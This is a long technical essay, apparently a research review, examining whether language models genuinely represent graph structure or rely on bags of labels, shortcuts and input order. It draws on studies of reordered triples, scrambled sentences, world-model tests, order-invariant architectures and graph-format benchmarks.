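AGENDA pairs abstracts of AI papers with facts that a program extracted from them, and its inputs also include each paper's title. The WebNLG scores probably cover only familiar subjects, because the same small T5 scored 65.05 on those and 45.37 on unfamiliar ones with the usual markers.

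BLEU somewhat overstates the bag's performance. If the reference is "Ned is the father of Rod" and the output is "Rod is the father of Ned", the two share all six words, three of five word pairs, two of four three-word sequences and one of three four-word sequences. The output scores 100 × (6/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4), or about 56, even though it reverses the fact. Outputs that score only two points lower could therefore contain a fair number of reversed relations.

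However, the sample outputs suggest another explanation. One shuffled input contained, among other labels, "German language", "Antwerp", "Antwerp International Airport", "Belgium", "Charles Michel" and "leader Name". The model trained on bags wrote that the airport serves Antwerp in Belgium, where people speak German and Charles Michel is the leader. Nothing in the input showed who led what. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the model matches the names to sentences about them that it saw in pretraining or later training. They conclude that most of the success on these two benchmarks "stems from their language modeling rather than their graph encoding capabilities".

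To check this, they gave both models false facts. When the input stated that the United States is part of California, the model trained on the proper sequence repeated the error, while the model trained on bags wrote that California is part of the United States. The bag model could not distinguish the false version from the true one, because both have the same bag. More surprisingly, when the only fact was that the United States is part of Amarillo, Texas, both models wrote that Amarillo is part of the United States. The model trained on the proper sequence produced the familiar fact even though its input gave the direction of the relation. Reordering cannot reveal this error, because a single triple has only one order.

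These few examples from a small model don't show how often it overrides its input, but the AMR result fits the explanation. AMR sentences are mostly specific statements from news and discussion, not common knowledge, so stored knowledge helps less. Ribeiro and colleagues measured this with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a language model is choosing between at each step, and found 7.8 for WebNLG's texts and 20.9 for AMR's. But AMR graphs are also more complex, and shuffling them removes the annotators' hints about word order, so stored knowledge may account for only part of the difference between the datasets.

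*When Structure Doesn't Help* (Xu, You and Ma, 2025) finds a similar pattern in networks whose nodes carry text, such as papers in a citation network. The study adapted Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to six such networks. The main task was to assign a node to a category. The model was right 69.48% of the time on average when given a structured description of the node's surroundings, including a numerical code for positions in the graph. It was right 74.49% of the time with a random sample of direct neighbours and no code, and 75.29% with the text of the node alone. On predicting whether two nodes have a link, it scored 83.91% with the random sample and 81.83% with the structured description.

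Xu and colleagues suggest that language models may treat such graphs mainly as unordered sets, but the averages hide large differences between datasets. On a network of university web pages, the node alone scored 91.13%, against 66.43% for the structured description, while on Cora, a citation network, neighbours helped. The random sample also uses some structure, since the graph determines which nodes are neighbours. The result reflects the benchmarks as much as the model. When a paper's abstract reveals its topic, a model gains little from the connections, whether or not it can represent them.

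*Attention Mechanisms Perspective* (2025) disrupts the connections in steps. On half of the datasets, the language models showed no significant reaction. On one dataset, built from the Wikipedia article on the Roman Empire, performance fell steadily as the disruption increased, which is evidence that the models had learned to use the connections there. Xu and colleagues' model did worse with structure than without it on a dataset of the same name. The two findings are compatible because a model can learn to depend on information even if it would perform better without it.

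### Models that accept scrambled sentences

*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) reports similar evidence from ordinary sentences. It tested whether models could tell if one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers scrambled both sentences in each pair 100 times, leaving no word in its original place. RoBERTa, a leading model of the time, labelled 90.6% of the original pairs correctly. For 98.7% of the pairs, it gave the correct label to at least one of the 100 scrambled versions.

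Random guessing would also produce a high second figure, because anyone who guesses among three labels 100 times will almost certainly be right at least once. A better measure is how often RoBERTa kept a correct answer. For pairs it had originally labelled correctly, it gave the correct label to 70.7% of the scrambled versions on average. A model that ignored word order would have scored 100%, so RoBERTa did use some information about order. It was still far more accurate on scrambled text than people were. Sinha and colleagues gave two experts 200 scrambled pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, and the experts were right on 58% and 38%.

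In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested RoBERTa and two related models on six yes-or-no tasks, scrambling the word order of one sentence in each input. On five of the tasks, between 75% and 90% of the correct answers stayed the same, where guessing would give 50%. On the sixth, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 51%.

They also swapped two nouns within a sentence, changing "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" to "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" On the task of recognizing duplicate questions, the models kept 87% of their correct answers after such swaps. Some of this stability is harmless, since swapping two nouns in a film review rarely changes whether the review is positive. But the swap in the marijuana question changes its meaning, so the two versions are not duplicates.

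Training can reduce this insensitivity. When Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled pairs, the share of pairs with at least one accepted scramble fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, and accuracy on normal pairs did not fall. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) describes models that learned to label scrambled input as invalid and, in most cases, stopped giving the original answer. Transformers can therefore use word order on these tasks, but their ordinary training data did little to require it.

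Sinha et al. and Pham et al. counted stable answers against a model, whereas Hoyle et al. counted them in its favour. Both readings make sense, because scrambling a sentence usually destroys its meaning, whereas reordering triples preserves it. But a model that treats its input as a bag of words or labels keeps its answer in both cases. Stability under reordering is therefore informative only if the model also changes its answer when the meaning changes.

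### Compression and distinction

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this idea into two formal tests. They consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, which computer scientists call deterministic finite automata. In a board game, the states are the positions, and moves lead from one position to the next. A continuation is a further sequence of moves, and it is valid if the rules allow every move in it.

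The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that if such an automaton has no redundant states, two states are different exactly when some continuation is valid from one and not from the other. A model that has recovered the rules should therefore allow the same set of continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state, which Vafa and colleagues call compression. It should also allow different sets of continuations after sequences that lead to different states, which they call distinction.

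To score a model on sequences s₁ and s₂, the test uses continuations that separate them, meaning those the rules allow after s₁ but not after s₂. Let B be the set of these continuations, excluding any with a shorter beginning that already separates s₁ from s₂. Let Bₘ be the corresponding set for the model, which counts as allowing a continuation if it gives each step a probability above a small threshold.

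- Recall is the share of B that the model, too, allows after s₁ and not after s₂.
- Precision is the share of Bₘ that the rules, too, allow after s₁ and not after s₂.

When s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state, the rules allow the same continuations after both, so anything in Bₘ is a mistake. Precision is then 0 if Bₘ has any members and, by convention, 1 if it is empty. The compression score averages this precision over many such pairs.

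Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the whole board is full. Only the number of disks in each column matters, so the moves 1, 2 and the moves 2, 1 lead to the same state, just as two orders of the same triples describe the same graph. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board. Yet with columns that hold 1,000 disks, its next move is valid in more than 99% of states, because a column is rarely full. It also scores perfectly on compression, because it allows the same continuations after any sequence.

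The model fails the distinction test. The moves 1, 1 leave room for 998 more disks in column 1, and the moves 1, 2 leave room for 999. Dropping 999 disks into column 1 is therefore valid only in the second case, but the model allows it in both. Its recall is 0 for every pair of different states. The model gives the constant answer described in the argument about triples, and it would get a perfect score on an order test alone.

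Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for trips in Manhattan, based on taxi records and a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A state here is the current intersection together with the destination. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks through the streets. The table shows their scores, where 1 is the best possible.

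| Training routes | Next turn is valid | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These models met the usual standards for having learned the map. Nearly every turn they proposed was legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But in nine out of ten cases, that model treated two routes to the same intersection as if they led to different places.

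The failure had practical consequences. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of this model's turns with random legal ones, it completed only 69% of its trips validly, and when they replaced 10%, it completed only 8%. The random-walk model still completed 97% when half of its turns were random. It had near-perfect distinction but failed compression half the time, the opposite of the Connect-4 guesser, so neither score can substitute for the other.

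Language models had similar problems with a puzzle that is closer to a set of triples. The input was a set of statements about where three people sat, and the state was the set of seating plans still possible. GPT-4, which is now several generations old, solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But its compression score was only 0.21, so when two sets of statements left the same seating plans possible, it usually allowed different further statements after each. Its distinction recall was 0.56.

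### Pairing each reordering with a change of meaning

Vafa and colleagues proved their results only for finite automata, but they expect the core ideas to extend further. For graphs the translation is simple. The graph takes the place of the state, a linearization takes the place of the sequence that leads there, and a question about the graph takes the place of a continuation. Let f(x, q) be the model's answer to question q about string x, and let a(g, q) be the correct answer for graph g. The two requirements become:

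f(l(g), q) = f(l′(g), q) for any two recoverable linearizations l and l′

f(l(g), q) ≠ f(l(g′), q) whenever a(g, q) ≠ a(g′, q)

The first line is the familiar order test. The second needs another graph g′ that differs from g in a way that matters for the question, and a meaning-changing edit provides one. Suppose the question is who the father is, and the graph has two triples:

```
Original:    (Ned, fatherOf, Rod)   (Maude, motherOf, Rod)
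Reordered:   (Maude, motherOf, Rod)   (Ned, fatherOf, Rod)
Edited:      (Rod, fatherOf, Ned)   (Maude, motherOf, Rod)
```

The correct answer is Ned for the first two lines and Rod for the third. Different ways of producing an answer then give different results:

| What the answer depends on | Same answer after reordering | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always "Ned") | yes | no |
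| The bag of labels | yes | no |
| Who is linked to whom, without direction | yes | no |
| The first name in the string | no | yes |
| The name just before "fatherOf" | yes | yes |
| The whole graph | yes | yes |

All of these rules give the right answer for the original string, or can do so by luck. The edit eliminates only the rules that ignore direction, and the reordering eliminates only the rule that depends on position.

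An edit from g to g′ can expose a model that works from a summary s only if s(g) = s(g′), so that the model cannot distinguish the two. Replacing "Ned" with "Homer" changes the bag of labels, so a model with no record of the connections could still respond correctly. Swapping a subject and an object keeps the bag the same. Exchanging "fatherOf" and "motherOf" can expose a model that has recorded directions but not which relation goes with which pair. The model should also have no stored facts about the names, or it may repeat the familiar version, as T5 did with Amarillo.

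The fifth row of the table shows that even the paired test has limits. A model can find the word "fatherOf" and copy the name before it, which uses one triple and requires no representation of how the triples fit together. Harder questions reduce this risk. Answering "Who has a child with Maude?" requires both triples and the fact that they share Rod, so finding one word is not enough. Requiring several steps makes the remaining shortcuts more elaborate and less likely, but it does not prove that the model represents the whole graph.

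### Models that cannot fail

Some researchers have changed the architecture so that order matters less or not at all. This improves the models but also changes what an order test can show about them.

Ribeiro, Zhang and Gurevych (2021), in *Structural Adapters in Pretrained Language Models for AMR-to-Text Generation*, kept T5's own parameters fixed and trained small additional modules, called adapters, between its layers. Theirs receive a list of the graph's connections alongside the string. For each token v, the adapter collects the internal states h of the tokens in neighbouring nodes and averages them:

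g_v = Σ_r (1 / |N_r(v)|) · Σ_{u ∈ N_r(v)} W_r h_u

Here r is the direction of the connection, N_r(v) is the set of v's neighbours in that direction, and W_r is a learned weight matrix. After some further processing, the adapter adds the result to T5's state for v. This step works like a layer of a graph neural network and does not depend on order.

They compared the adapters with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains all of T5's parameters further on the task. Unlike Hoyle and colleagues, they used the same kind of order in training and testing. The BLEU scores on AMR were:

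| Order in training and testing | Fine-tuned T5 | T5 with structural adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 38.0 | 42.1 |
| Reconfigured | 35.6 | 39.2 |
| Random | 31.3 | 37.2 |

The advantage was largest under random order, at 5.9 points. Adapters that did not receive the connections gained only 0.9, so the improvement did not come from simply adding modules. Order does not fully explain it either, because replacing variables with concepts removed information from the strings, and the list of connections restores some of it.

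This model could still have failed an order test. It lost 4.9 points when the input changed from canonical to random order, compared with 6.7 for fine-tuned T5, so it is more robust to order but not invariant. Order still affects it because the states h that the adapters average come from a transformer that uses the tokens' positions in the string.

The Graph Transformer Language Model goes further. Vajda (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*, built it from Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary language model with about a billion parameters. Each node of the graph has its own text, and the input contains these texts one after another. In a transformer, attention gives every pair of tokens a score that determines how much information passes between them. For token i in node u and token j in node v, Vajda's model calculates

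score(i, j) = (Qᵢ · Kⱼ) / √d + b(u, v)

The first term is standard. Qᵢ and Kⱼ are lists of numbers computed from the two tokens and their positions, and d is the length of each list. The added term b(u, v), an attention bias, depends on how the two nodes relate in the graph, such as how many steps apart they are and which direction the edges run. Vajda also restarted positions from zero at the beginning of each node's text and let every token in the graph draw on every other, not only on those before it.

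Moving a node's text to another place in the input leaves the positions within that text unchanged, so Qᵢ and Kⱼ stay the same. The term b(u, v) also stays the same because it comes from the graph. Each token therefore has the same scores for the same set of tokens, and its new state is a weighted sum over that set, so it doesn't change either. The same argument applies to every layer, so the answer doesn't depend on the order of the nodes.

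Vajda tested this on graphs whose nodes contained filler text from Wikipedia, an access code, and references to two other nodes, one of which was a decoy. The model had to start at a given node, follow the correct references for two or four steps, and report the code it reached. Its prediction stayed the same in 11,997 of 12,000 combinations of graph and order. The other three changed because computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition can affect the last digits.

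For comparison, Vajda trained the same Llama model on the same graphs as plain text. On two-step questions about graphs with 128 nodes, it was right 94.0% of the time when the nodes on the path came first and in the right order, but only 37.3% of the time when they came in reverse about three quarters of the way through the input. The graphs and questions were identical, so order alone changed its accuracy by 56.7 percentage points.

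The 11,997 unchanged predictions are not evidence that the Graph Transformer Language Model represents graphs, because the proof uses nothing about what the model has learned. Vajda confirmed the property numerically on a version whose graph-related parameters were still random, so it could not have learned anything about graphs. P(pass | R) and P(pass | not R) are both 1, so by Bayes' rule a pass does not change the odds that the model represents graphs.

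Vajda trained a variant of the model with b(u, v) set to zero everywhere and compared it with the full model on GraphQA, a set of questions about abstract graphs, such as how many edges a graph has or whether a path connects two nodes. The text of each GraphQA node is only its identifier, so the variant received a list of node names and no edges. It is still as invariant as the full model, because zero does not depend on the order of the nodes and the proof therefore applies. The full model answered 85.7% of the questions correctly on average, while the variant scored 33.2%.

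A defender of such architectures can accept all this and reply that the important evidence is accuracy, not the order test. Built-in invariance removes one source of error, and accuracy then has to show whether the model uses the structure. Accuracy also becomes easier to interpret, because a score on one order holds for all of them. On four-step questions in the order experiment, the full model scored between 94% and 98%, depending on the size of the graph, while the text-fed model never exceeded 25%. Vajda also calculated that knowing only the distances between nodes would allow 15.6% accuracy on three-step questions in graphs with 32 nodes. The model scored 99%, so it was not simply picking a node at the right distance.

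This reply is sound for tasks that require the structure, and the gap between 33.2% and 85.7% on GraphQA is good evidence that the full model uses the connections. The reply is much weaker for other benchmarks. On the citation networks Cora and PubMed, Vajda found a smaller difference between the full model and the variant without graph information, in line with what Xu and colleagues found for Vicuna. On WebNLG, T5 scored within two BLEU points of its full-graph result when given only the labels. A high score is evidence of structure only to the extent that it exceeds the score a model can achieve from the bag of labels on the same task.

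## The case that a model can fail while representing the structure

A model whose answers change with the order of its input fails the criterion of Hoyle and colleagues, but it may still represent the graph. Suppose the input is a long list of family triples and the question is "Who has a child with Maude?" The answer depends on (Ned, fatherOf, Rod) and (Maude, motherOf, Rod). Suppose also that the model usually answers correctly when these two triples are adjacent but often fails when forty others separate them. It may never connect the two facts, relying instead on a shortcut that works best when they are adjacent. It may also connect them in one order but not the other, or connect them in both and make a mistake later, when producing the answer.

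To separate these possibilities, let A(σ) be the model's accuracy when the triples come in order σ. Let b(σ) be the probability that it builds a correct record of the relevant part of the graph, u(σ) the probability that it then answers correctly, and g(σ) the probability that it answers correctly without such a record. Then

A(σ) = b(σ) · u(σ) + (1 − b(σ)) · g(σ)

Three very different models can have the same accuracy:

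| Model | Convenient order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks a representation | b = 0, g = 0.9 | b = 0, g = 0.6 |
| Sometimes fails to build it | b = 1, u = 0.9 | b = 2/3, u = 0.9, g = 0 |
| Builds it but sometimes fails to use it | b = 1, u = 0.9 | b = 1, u = 0.6 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 60% in every row, and an order test measures only this drop. If the test uses a score like BLEU, the score can fall even when every output is accurate.

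### Faithful texts that score lower

Kedzie and McKeown (2020), in *Controllable Meaning Representation to Text Generation*, trained models to describe restaurants and video games. Each input was a set of attributes and values, such as "area = city centre", which one could also write as triples that share a subject. During training, the attributes came in the order in which the reference sentence mentioned them. A model trained this way follows the order of its input:

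| Order of the facts | Output |
|---|---|
| Name, type, area | Aromi is a coffee shop in the city centre. |
| Type, name, area | There is a coffee shop called Aromi in the city centre. |
| Type, area, name | For coffee in the centre of the city, try Aromi. |

All three sentences are accurate. If the first is the reference, the second has a BLEU score of about 48 (100 × (9/11 × 6/10 × 4/9 × 2/8)^(1/4), ignoring punctuation). The third scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. "Rod is the father of Ned", which reversed the fact in the reference, scored 56. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole dataset, often with several references per input, so real scores are less extreme.

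This model also fails the formal criterion, since the probability it assigns to each sentence changes with the order of the facts. But it gets the facts right, and the order affects only what it mentions first.

Kedzie and McKeown measured accuracy separately from wording. They counted the attributes that each output omitted, got wrong or added, and divided the total by the number of attributes in the input. They then gave each trained model the same restaurant facts in two orders, one from a small network that generates a natural order and the other from the human reference sentence. ROUGE-L in the table is another measure of overlap, based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

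| Model | Order of the facts | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Proposed | 66.3 | 68.9 | 0.26% |
| Recurrent network | From the reference | 69.8 | 77.3 | 0.84% |
| Transformer | Proposed | 67.0 | 69.0 | 0.00% |
| Transformer | From the reference | 69.3 | 77.0 | 0.76% |
| BART, a pretrained transformer | Proposed | 66.6 | 69.2 | 0.20% |
| BART, a pretrained transformer | From the reference | 68.3 | 77.1 | 0.70% |

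With the reference order, each model scored higher on both measures of overlap but made more factual errors. The same happened with the video games. One order can therefore produce a higher BLEU score than another but lower accuracy.

They also put the facts in random orders, which tests whether order affects factual accuracy. BART made errors on 0.42% of restaurant attributes in random order and 0.64% when the small network rearranged the same facts. For video games, which had much less training data, the figures were 2.30% and 1.34%. Order therefore made little difference to accuracy for restaurants and somewhat more for games. These error rates are lower than BART's own would be, because a program chose the most accurate of eight candidate outputs. The task is also structurally simple, because all the facts have the same subject and the model never has to work out who is related to whom.

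A defender of the criterion can reply with the results for T5. When Hoyle and colleagues tested the canonically trained model on randomized AMR graphs, it lost 20.6 BLEU points. Training on random orders recovered 16.9 of them. The test inputs and the measure were the same, so a random order does not by itself force a low score. On this reading, the measure explains at most the remaining 3.7 points.

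That reply goes too far, because training on random orders also makes a model less likely to mention things in the order it reads them, so some of the 16.9 points may still reflect wording. Only a count of factual errors could separate those points from the rest. The stronger reply is that order also affects tasks with a definite right answer, where wording doesn't matter.

### Orders that make the task harder

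Many questions about a graph require a model to find a node's neighbours. Here is one directed graph as a sorted and a shuffled edge list:

```
Sorted:    (1, 2) (1, 3) (1, 6) (2, 4) (3, 4) (4, 5) (6, 5)
Shuffled:  (4, 5) (1, 6) (3, 4) (1, 2) (6, 5) (2, 4) (1, 3)
```

In the sorted list, a reader looking for the nodes that node 1 points to finds 2, 3 and 6 in the first three edges. The fourth edge starts with 2, so the reader can stop there. In the shuffled list, the reader has to check every edge, and would miss node 3 by stopping after the sixth.

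The difference grows when a task needs many lookups. Herbst and colleagues give the example of a graph with 19 nodes and 33 undirected edges. Finding every node's neighbours in a shuffled list means reading all 33 edges 19 times, or 627 reads. A sorted list that includes each edge in both directions takes only 66 reads, not counting the work of finding where each node's edges begin. Sorting the shuffled list first is also possible, but it adds work and another chance for mistakes.

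These counts apply to a person or a simple program. A transformer's attention can compare one token with all the earlier ones in a single step, so 627 reads don't take it ten times as long as 66. The model still has to collect every relevant edge from scattered places, and Herbst and colleagues suggest that errors arise in this step.

If order changes the work a model has to do, the best order should depend on the task. Ge, Liu and colleagues found this pattern in *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?* (2024), although the models they tested, mainly GPT-3.5, are now several generations old. Their dataset, GraphDO, has 8,500 cases covering six tasks. Besides random order, they used breadth-first order, which lists all of a node's edges before its neighbours' edges, and depth-first order, which follows one path as far as it goes before turning back. The table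 gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five styles of prompt.

| Task | Random | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a path between two nodes? | 78.36 | 89.43 | 85.21 |
| Does the graph contain a cycle? | 64.50 | 72.71 | 67.93 |
| Find the shortest path | 30.14 | 51.29 | 45.43 |
| Arrange the nodes so that every edge points forward | 46.93 | 55.43 | 63.21 |
| Find a path that visits every node once | 31.50 | 42.86 | 52.43 |

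Breadth-first order was best for finding the shortest path, which a breadth-first search finds as soon as it reaches the target. Depth-first order was best for finding a path through all the nodes, which requires following long chains. Order mattered less in the sixth task, predicting the category of a node in a citation network.

An order can also help by giving away part of the answer. Ge and colleagues tested this by listing edges along the shortest path between the two nodes in the question. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose to 78.57%, compared with 67.50% for breadth-first order. Listing edges along the longest path gave about the same accuracy as random order. Because 78.57% is well short of 100%, they concluded that overlap with the answer is only part of the effect and that good orders improve a model's understanding of the graph. But a model could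 also fall short of 100% by copying the answer imperfectly. The longest-path result also counts against their conclusion, because that order keeps connected edges together too and didn't help. Ge and colleagues attribute the effect to a bias in how attention weighs different positions, but say they have no theoretical explanation.

*Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* reported a still larger effect, a 56.7-point drop when the nodes on a path appeared late in the input and in reverse order.

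The order of rules and facts also makes no difference to what follows from them. "If A then B", "if B then C" and "A is true" imply that C is true in any order. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave four models such problems with 4 to 12 rules and required a complete, valid proof. All the models did best when the rules came in the order of the proof, so that the model could apply each rule as soon as it read it. When the problem had 12 rules, all needed for the proof, GPT-4-turbo was right 96.5% of the time in that order and between 76.0% and 84.5% of the time in the others. Google's PaLM 2-L fell from 88.0% to 57.5% when the order was reversed.

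The errors suggest how this happened. The models tended to apply rules in the order given, and when the next rule did not apply yet, they sometimes invented the fact it required. For GPT-4-turbo, the share of proofs with an invented fact rose from 1.5% to between 10.0% and 12.5%.

A 12-rule proof fails if any one step goes wrong, so a small loss of reliability has a large effect. If each step goes wrong independently with probability e, the whole proof is correct with probability

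(1 − e)¹²

An accuracy of 96.5% then corresponds to a per-step error rate e of about 0.3%, and an accuracy of 76.0% to about 2.3%. Even in its worst order, GPT-4-turbo would have got nearly 98% of the steps right. A model that did not represent how the rules connect would be unlikely to do that well. This argument does not extend to the weaker models. GPT-3.5-turbo completed 30.0% of these proofs in the best order and at most 2.0% in any other.

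Chen and colleagues also rearranged sentences in school mathematics problems. In one, a man withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses ten bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills, which leaves him with 240 bills. When the sentence about the lost bills came last, the models subtracted ten at the end, and the answer printed in the paper is 290. Each calculation in that answer is correct, but the model mistook the order of the text for the order of events, so it failed to build the right structure. Across 220 pairs of original and reordered problems, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. These figures probably overstate the effect of an arbitrary reordering, because when choosing what to rewrite, Chen and colleagues searched for orders that made a model fail.

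Earlier psychological studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that people also use premises more easily when they appear in the order of the proof, though order affects people's accuracy much less than models'. We don't conclude from this that people cannot represent an argument.

A good objection to this explanation is that the count of 627 reads assumes the reader goes back to the list for each lookup. Someone who has drawn the graph on paper no longer needs the list, so its order no longer matters. If a model's accuracy depends on how easily it can look things up in the text, perhaps it has no finished record of the graph and works from the text itself. However, drawing the graph is also harder from a shuffled list, so a model that attempts it may leave out an edge and answer wrongly because its record is incomplete. In the terms used above, b(σ) falls, but not to zero.

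### Forms that a model has seldom seen

A model may also do worse on a new order simply because it has practised on another one. Herbst and colleagues' study, which they released in 2025 and revised in 2026, helps to separate this from the added work, since it compares models with and without special training on graphs. They used 49 of the tasks in a benchmark called Erdős, with 100 graphs for each, and collected more than 1.5 million answers from six models:

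- Qwen, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, is a general-purpose model from Alibaba Cloud with no special training on graphs.
- G1, in the same two sizes, is Qwen after further training on Erdős problems, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.
- gpt-oss, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, is an open model from OpenAI, also with no special training on graphs.

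The settings made each model always give the same answer to the same input, so random sampling did not cause differences between orders. The standard Erdős format lists each graph's edges in breadth-first order from node 1.

### What happened when the edges moved

An adjacency list gives each node followed by its neighbours, so a node's neighbours stay together on one line however one shuffles the list. If the added work causes the errors, shuffling should do much less harm to an adjacency list than to an edge list. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for the 7-billion-parameter models.

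| Task and model | Sorted edge list | Shuffled edge list | Shuffled adjacency list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find neighbours, Qwen | 72.0 | 52.1 | 86.3 |
| Find neighbours, G1 | 100.0 | 84.7 | 96.2 |
| Find shortest path, Qwen | 30.0 | 31.3 | 38.8 |
| Find shortest path, G1 | 74.0 | 49.0 | 69.8 |

The results for finding neighbours fit this prediction well. Qwen did better with a shuffled adjacency list than with a sorted edge list. The edge lists gave each undirected edge only once, so even the sorted one didn't keep all of a node's neighbours together.

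The shortest-path results also point to practice. G1's special training put it 44.0 points ahead of Qwen on sorted edge lists but only 17.7 points ahead on shuffled ones. If G1 had learned a method that worked equally well on any list of edges, the two gains should have been closer. Shuffling also lowers accuracy at counting edges, which takes one pass through the list in any order. Qwen's accuracy fell from 78.0% on sorted lists to 43.1% on shuffled ones, and G1's fell from 97.0% in its training format to 87.5%. The extra work of finding neighbours cannot explain these drops, but they aren't conclusive evidence for practice, because a sorted list may also make it easier to keep track of position while counting.

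Across the 49 tasks, G1 was the most sensitive to changes in the data structure and the order of edges, while gpt-oss stayed fairly steady. The larger gpt-oss model found the shortest path about 98% of the time whether or not the edges were shuffled, but its accuracy on maximum flow, the largest amount that can pass through a network from one node to another, fell from 81.0% to 44.6%.

### What happened when the labels or the syntax changed

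In another experiment, Herbst and colleagues gave the nodes of each graph ten random numberings and re-sorted the edges each time. G1's accuracy changed more than Qwen's.

In a bipartite graph, the nodes form two groups and every edge runs from one group to the other. The task is to choose as many edges as possible without using any node twice. In the standard Erdős problems, the groups always followed the numbering, with nodes 1 to x in one group and all the higher numbers in the other. G1 could therefore learn to divide the nodes by number without examining the edges. When the nodes were numbered randomly, the groups no longer followed the numbering, and G1's performance dropped. G1's larger version also solved 85.0% of these problems when the edge list was sorted but only 7.9% when it was shuffled, although shuffling doesn't change the numbering. G1 seems to have relied on both the numbering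 and the order of the edges.

For tasks with a numerical answer, Herbst and colleagues also measured how much the answers to the same graph differed across the ten numberings. They divided the gap between the highest and lowest answer by the range of answers for that task, so 0 means the numbering made no difference. G1's answers generally varied less than Qwen's. The researchers found that most of this improvement came from G1 being right more often, not from a general insensitivity to labels.

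Higher accuracy alone makes a model's answers agree more often, because each graph has only one correct answer. If a model is right 95% of the time on each of two numberings, and its errors are independent, it answers both correctly for about 90% of graphs. At 30% accuracy, it does so for only 9%. A fall in sensitivity therefore has to be compared with the change in accuracy before it counts as evidence of invariance. On some of the hardest tasks, G1's answers became more consistent without becoming noticeably more accurate, so it was giving the same wrong answer to different numberings more often.

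The third set of changes concerned syntax. Herbst and colleagues wrote each edge list in the standard Erdős format, in JSON, and as code for NetworkX and PyG, two Python libraries for graphs. For every task they calculated the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the four formats. The averages, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5.98 | 5.86 |
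| G1 | 9.69 | 10.51 |
| gpt-oss | 5.41 | 3.45 |

G1's larger version did best in its training format on 28 of the 49 tasks. Qwen's larger version did best with JSON on 24 tasks, although its average accuracy was only 34%. The larger gpt-oss model averaged 88% in every format except PyG.

Most of G1's variation came from PyG, which is more than a change of style. PyG lists the starting points of all the edges first and then all the end points. The family graph with edges (1, 2), (1, 3) and (4, 2) becomes

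```
[1, 1, 4], [2, 3, 2]
```

To find Maude's child, a model must see that her number, 4, is third in the first list and then take the third number in the second. This requires careful counting when the lists are long. G1's poor results with PyG may therefore come from the extra counting as much as from unfamiliarity with the format.

Herbst and colleagues also tried 12 new tasks that involve calculating quantities from the eigenvalues of a graph's matrix. If G1 had learned to represent graphs in general, one might expect it to do better than Qwen on these too. The larger version of G1 had smaller errors than Qwen on only 7 of the 12 tasks, and on 6 it did no better than always guessing the average answer. In the outputs the researchers read, G1 often began with a sensible derivation but switched to rules of thumb when the calculation became complicated. A model that represented every edge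 could still fail at that point, so these results show limited transfer but not necessarily a missing representation.

### Why relabelling is the cleaner test

A drop in accuracy after reordering may come from the added work, but relabelling should add no work because it changes only the numbers, not the steps. Herbst and colleagues therefore expect relabelling to cause no systematic change in accuracy, as long as the original numbers contain no hints about the answer and the model has no strong preference for certain positions. A consistent drop after relabelling means the model was using the numbers for something other than telling the nodes apart, as G1 did with the bipartite graphs.

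In practice, the test can change more than the nodes' numbers. Sorting the edges after relabelling, as Herbst and colleagues did, can change their order. If Ned and Maude trade numbers in the family graph, for example, Maude's edge moves from last place to first. Leaving the edges where they are avoids this, but the starting numbers may then no longer be in ascending order, which could be unfamiliar to the model. Sorting at least keeps each node's outgoing edges together, so it changes the model's task much less than shuffling does.

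The new labels must also be arbitrary. Xypolopoulos, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Linearization Methods for Reasoning on Graphs with Large Language Models*, numbered nodes by importance, so that the node with the most edges was always 0. They asked Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for the largest number of edges at any node. With the edges listed by importance in both cases, it was right 25.60% of the time with random labels and 39.11% with ranked labels. Ranked labels make the task easier by indicating which node has the most edges, so comparing them with random labels measures how much that hint helps.

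Relabelling can't replace reordering either. It doesn't test whether a model can connect facts that are far apart in the text, and it can't be used on graphs like WebNLG's, whose names carry meaning.

### Whether a representation that depends on order counts

Defenders of the criterion can accept much of this and still reject the conclusion. They can argue that a state that forms only for convenient orders encodes something about the order rather than the graph, because the graph is what all the orders have in common. On this view, saying that the model failed to build the representation describes the failure more precisely, but the failure still counts against the claim that the model represents the graph.

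The disagreement is partly about which of two claims is at issue. Write r(x) for the model's internal state after reading string x.

- Weaker claim: for some linearization l, r(l(g)) encodes the graph g.
- Stronger claim: for every recoverable linearization l, r(l(g)) encodes the graph g.

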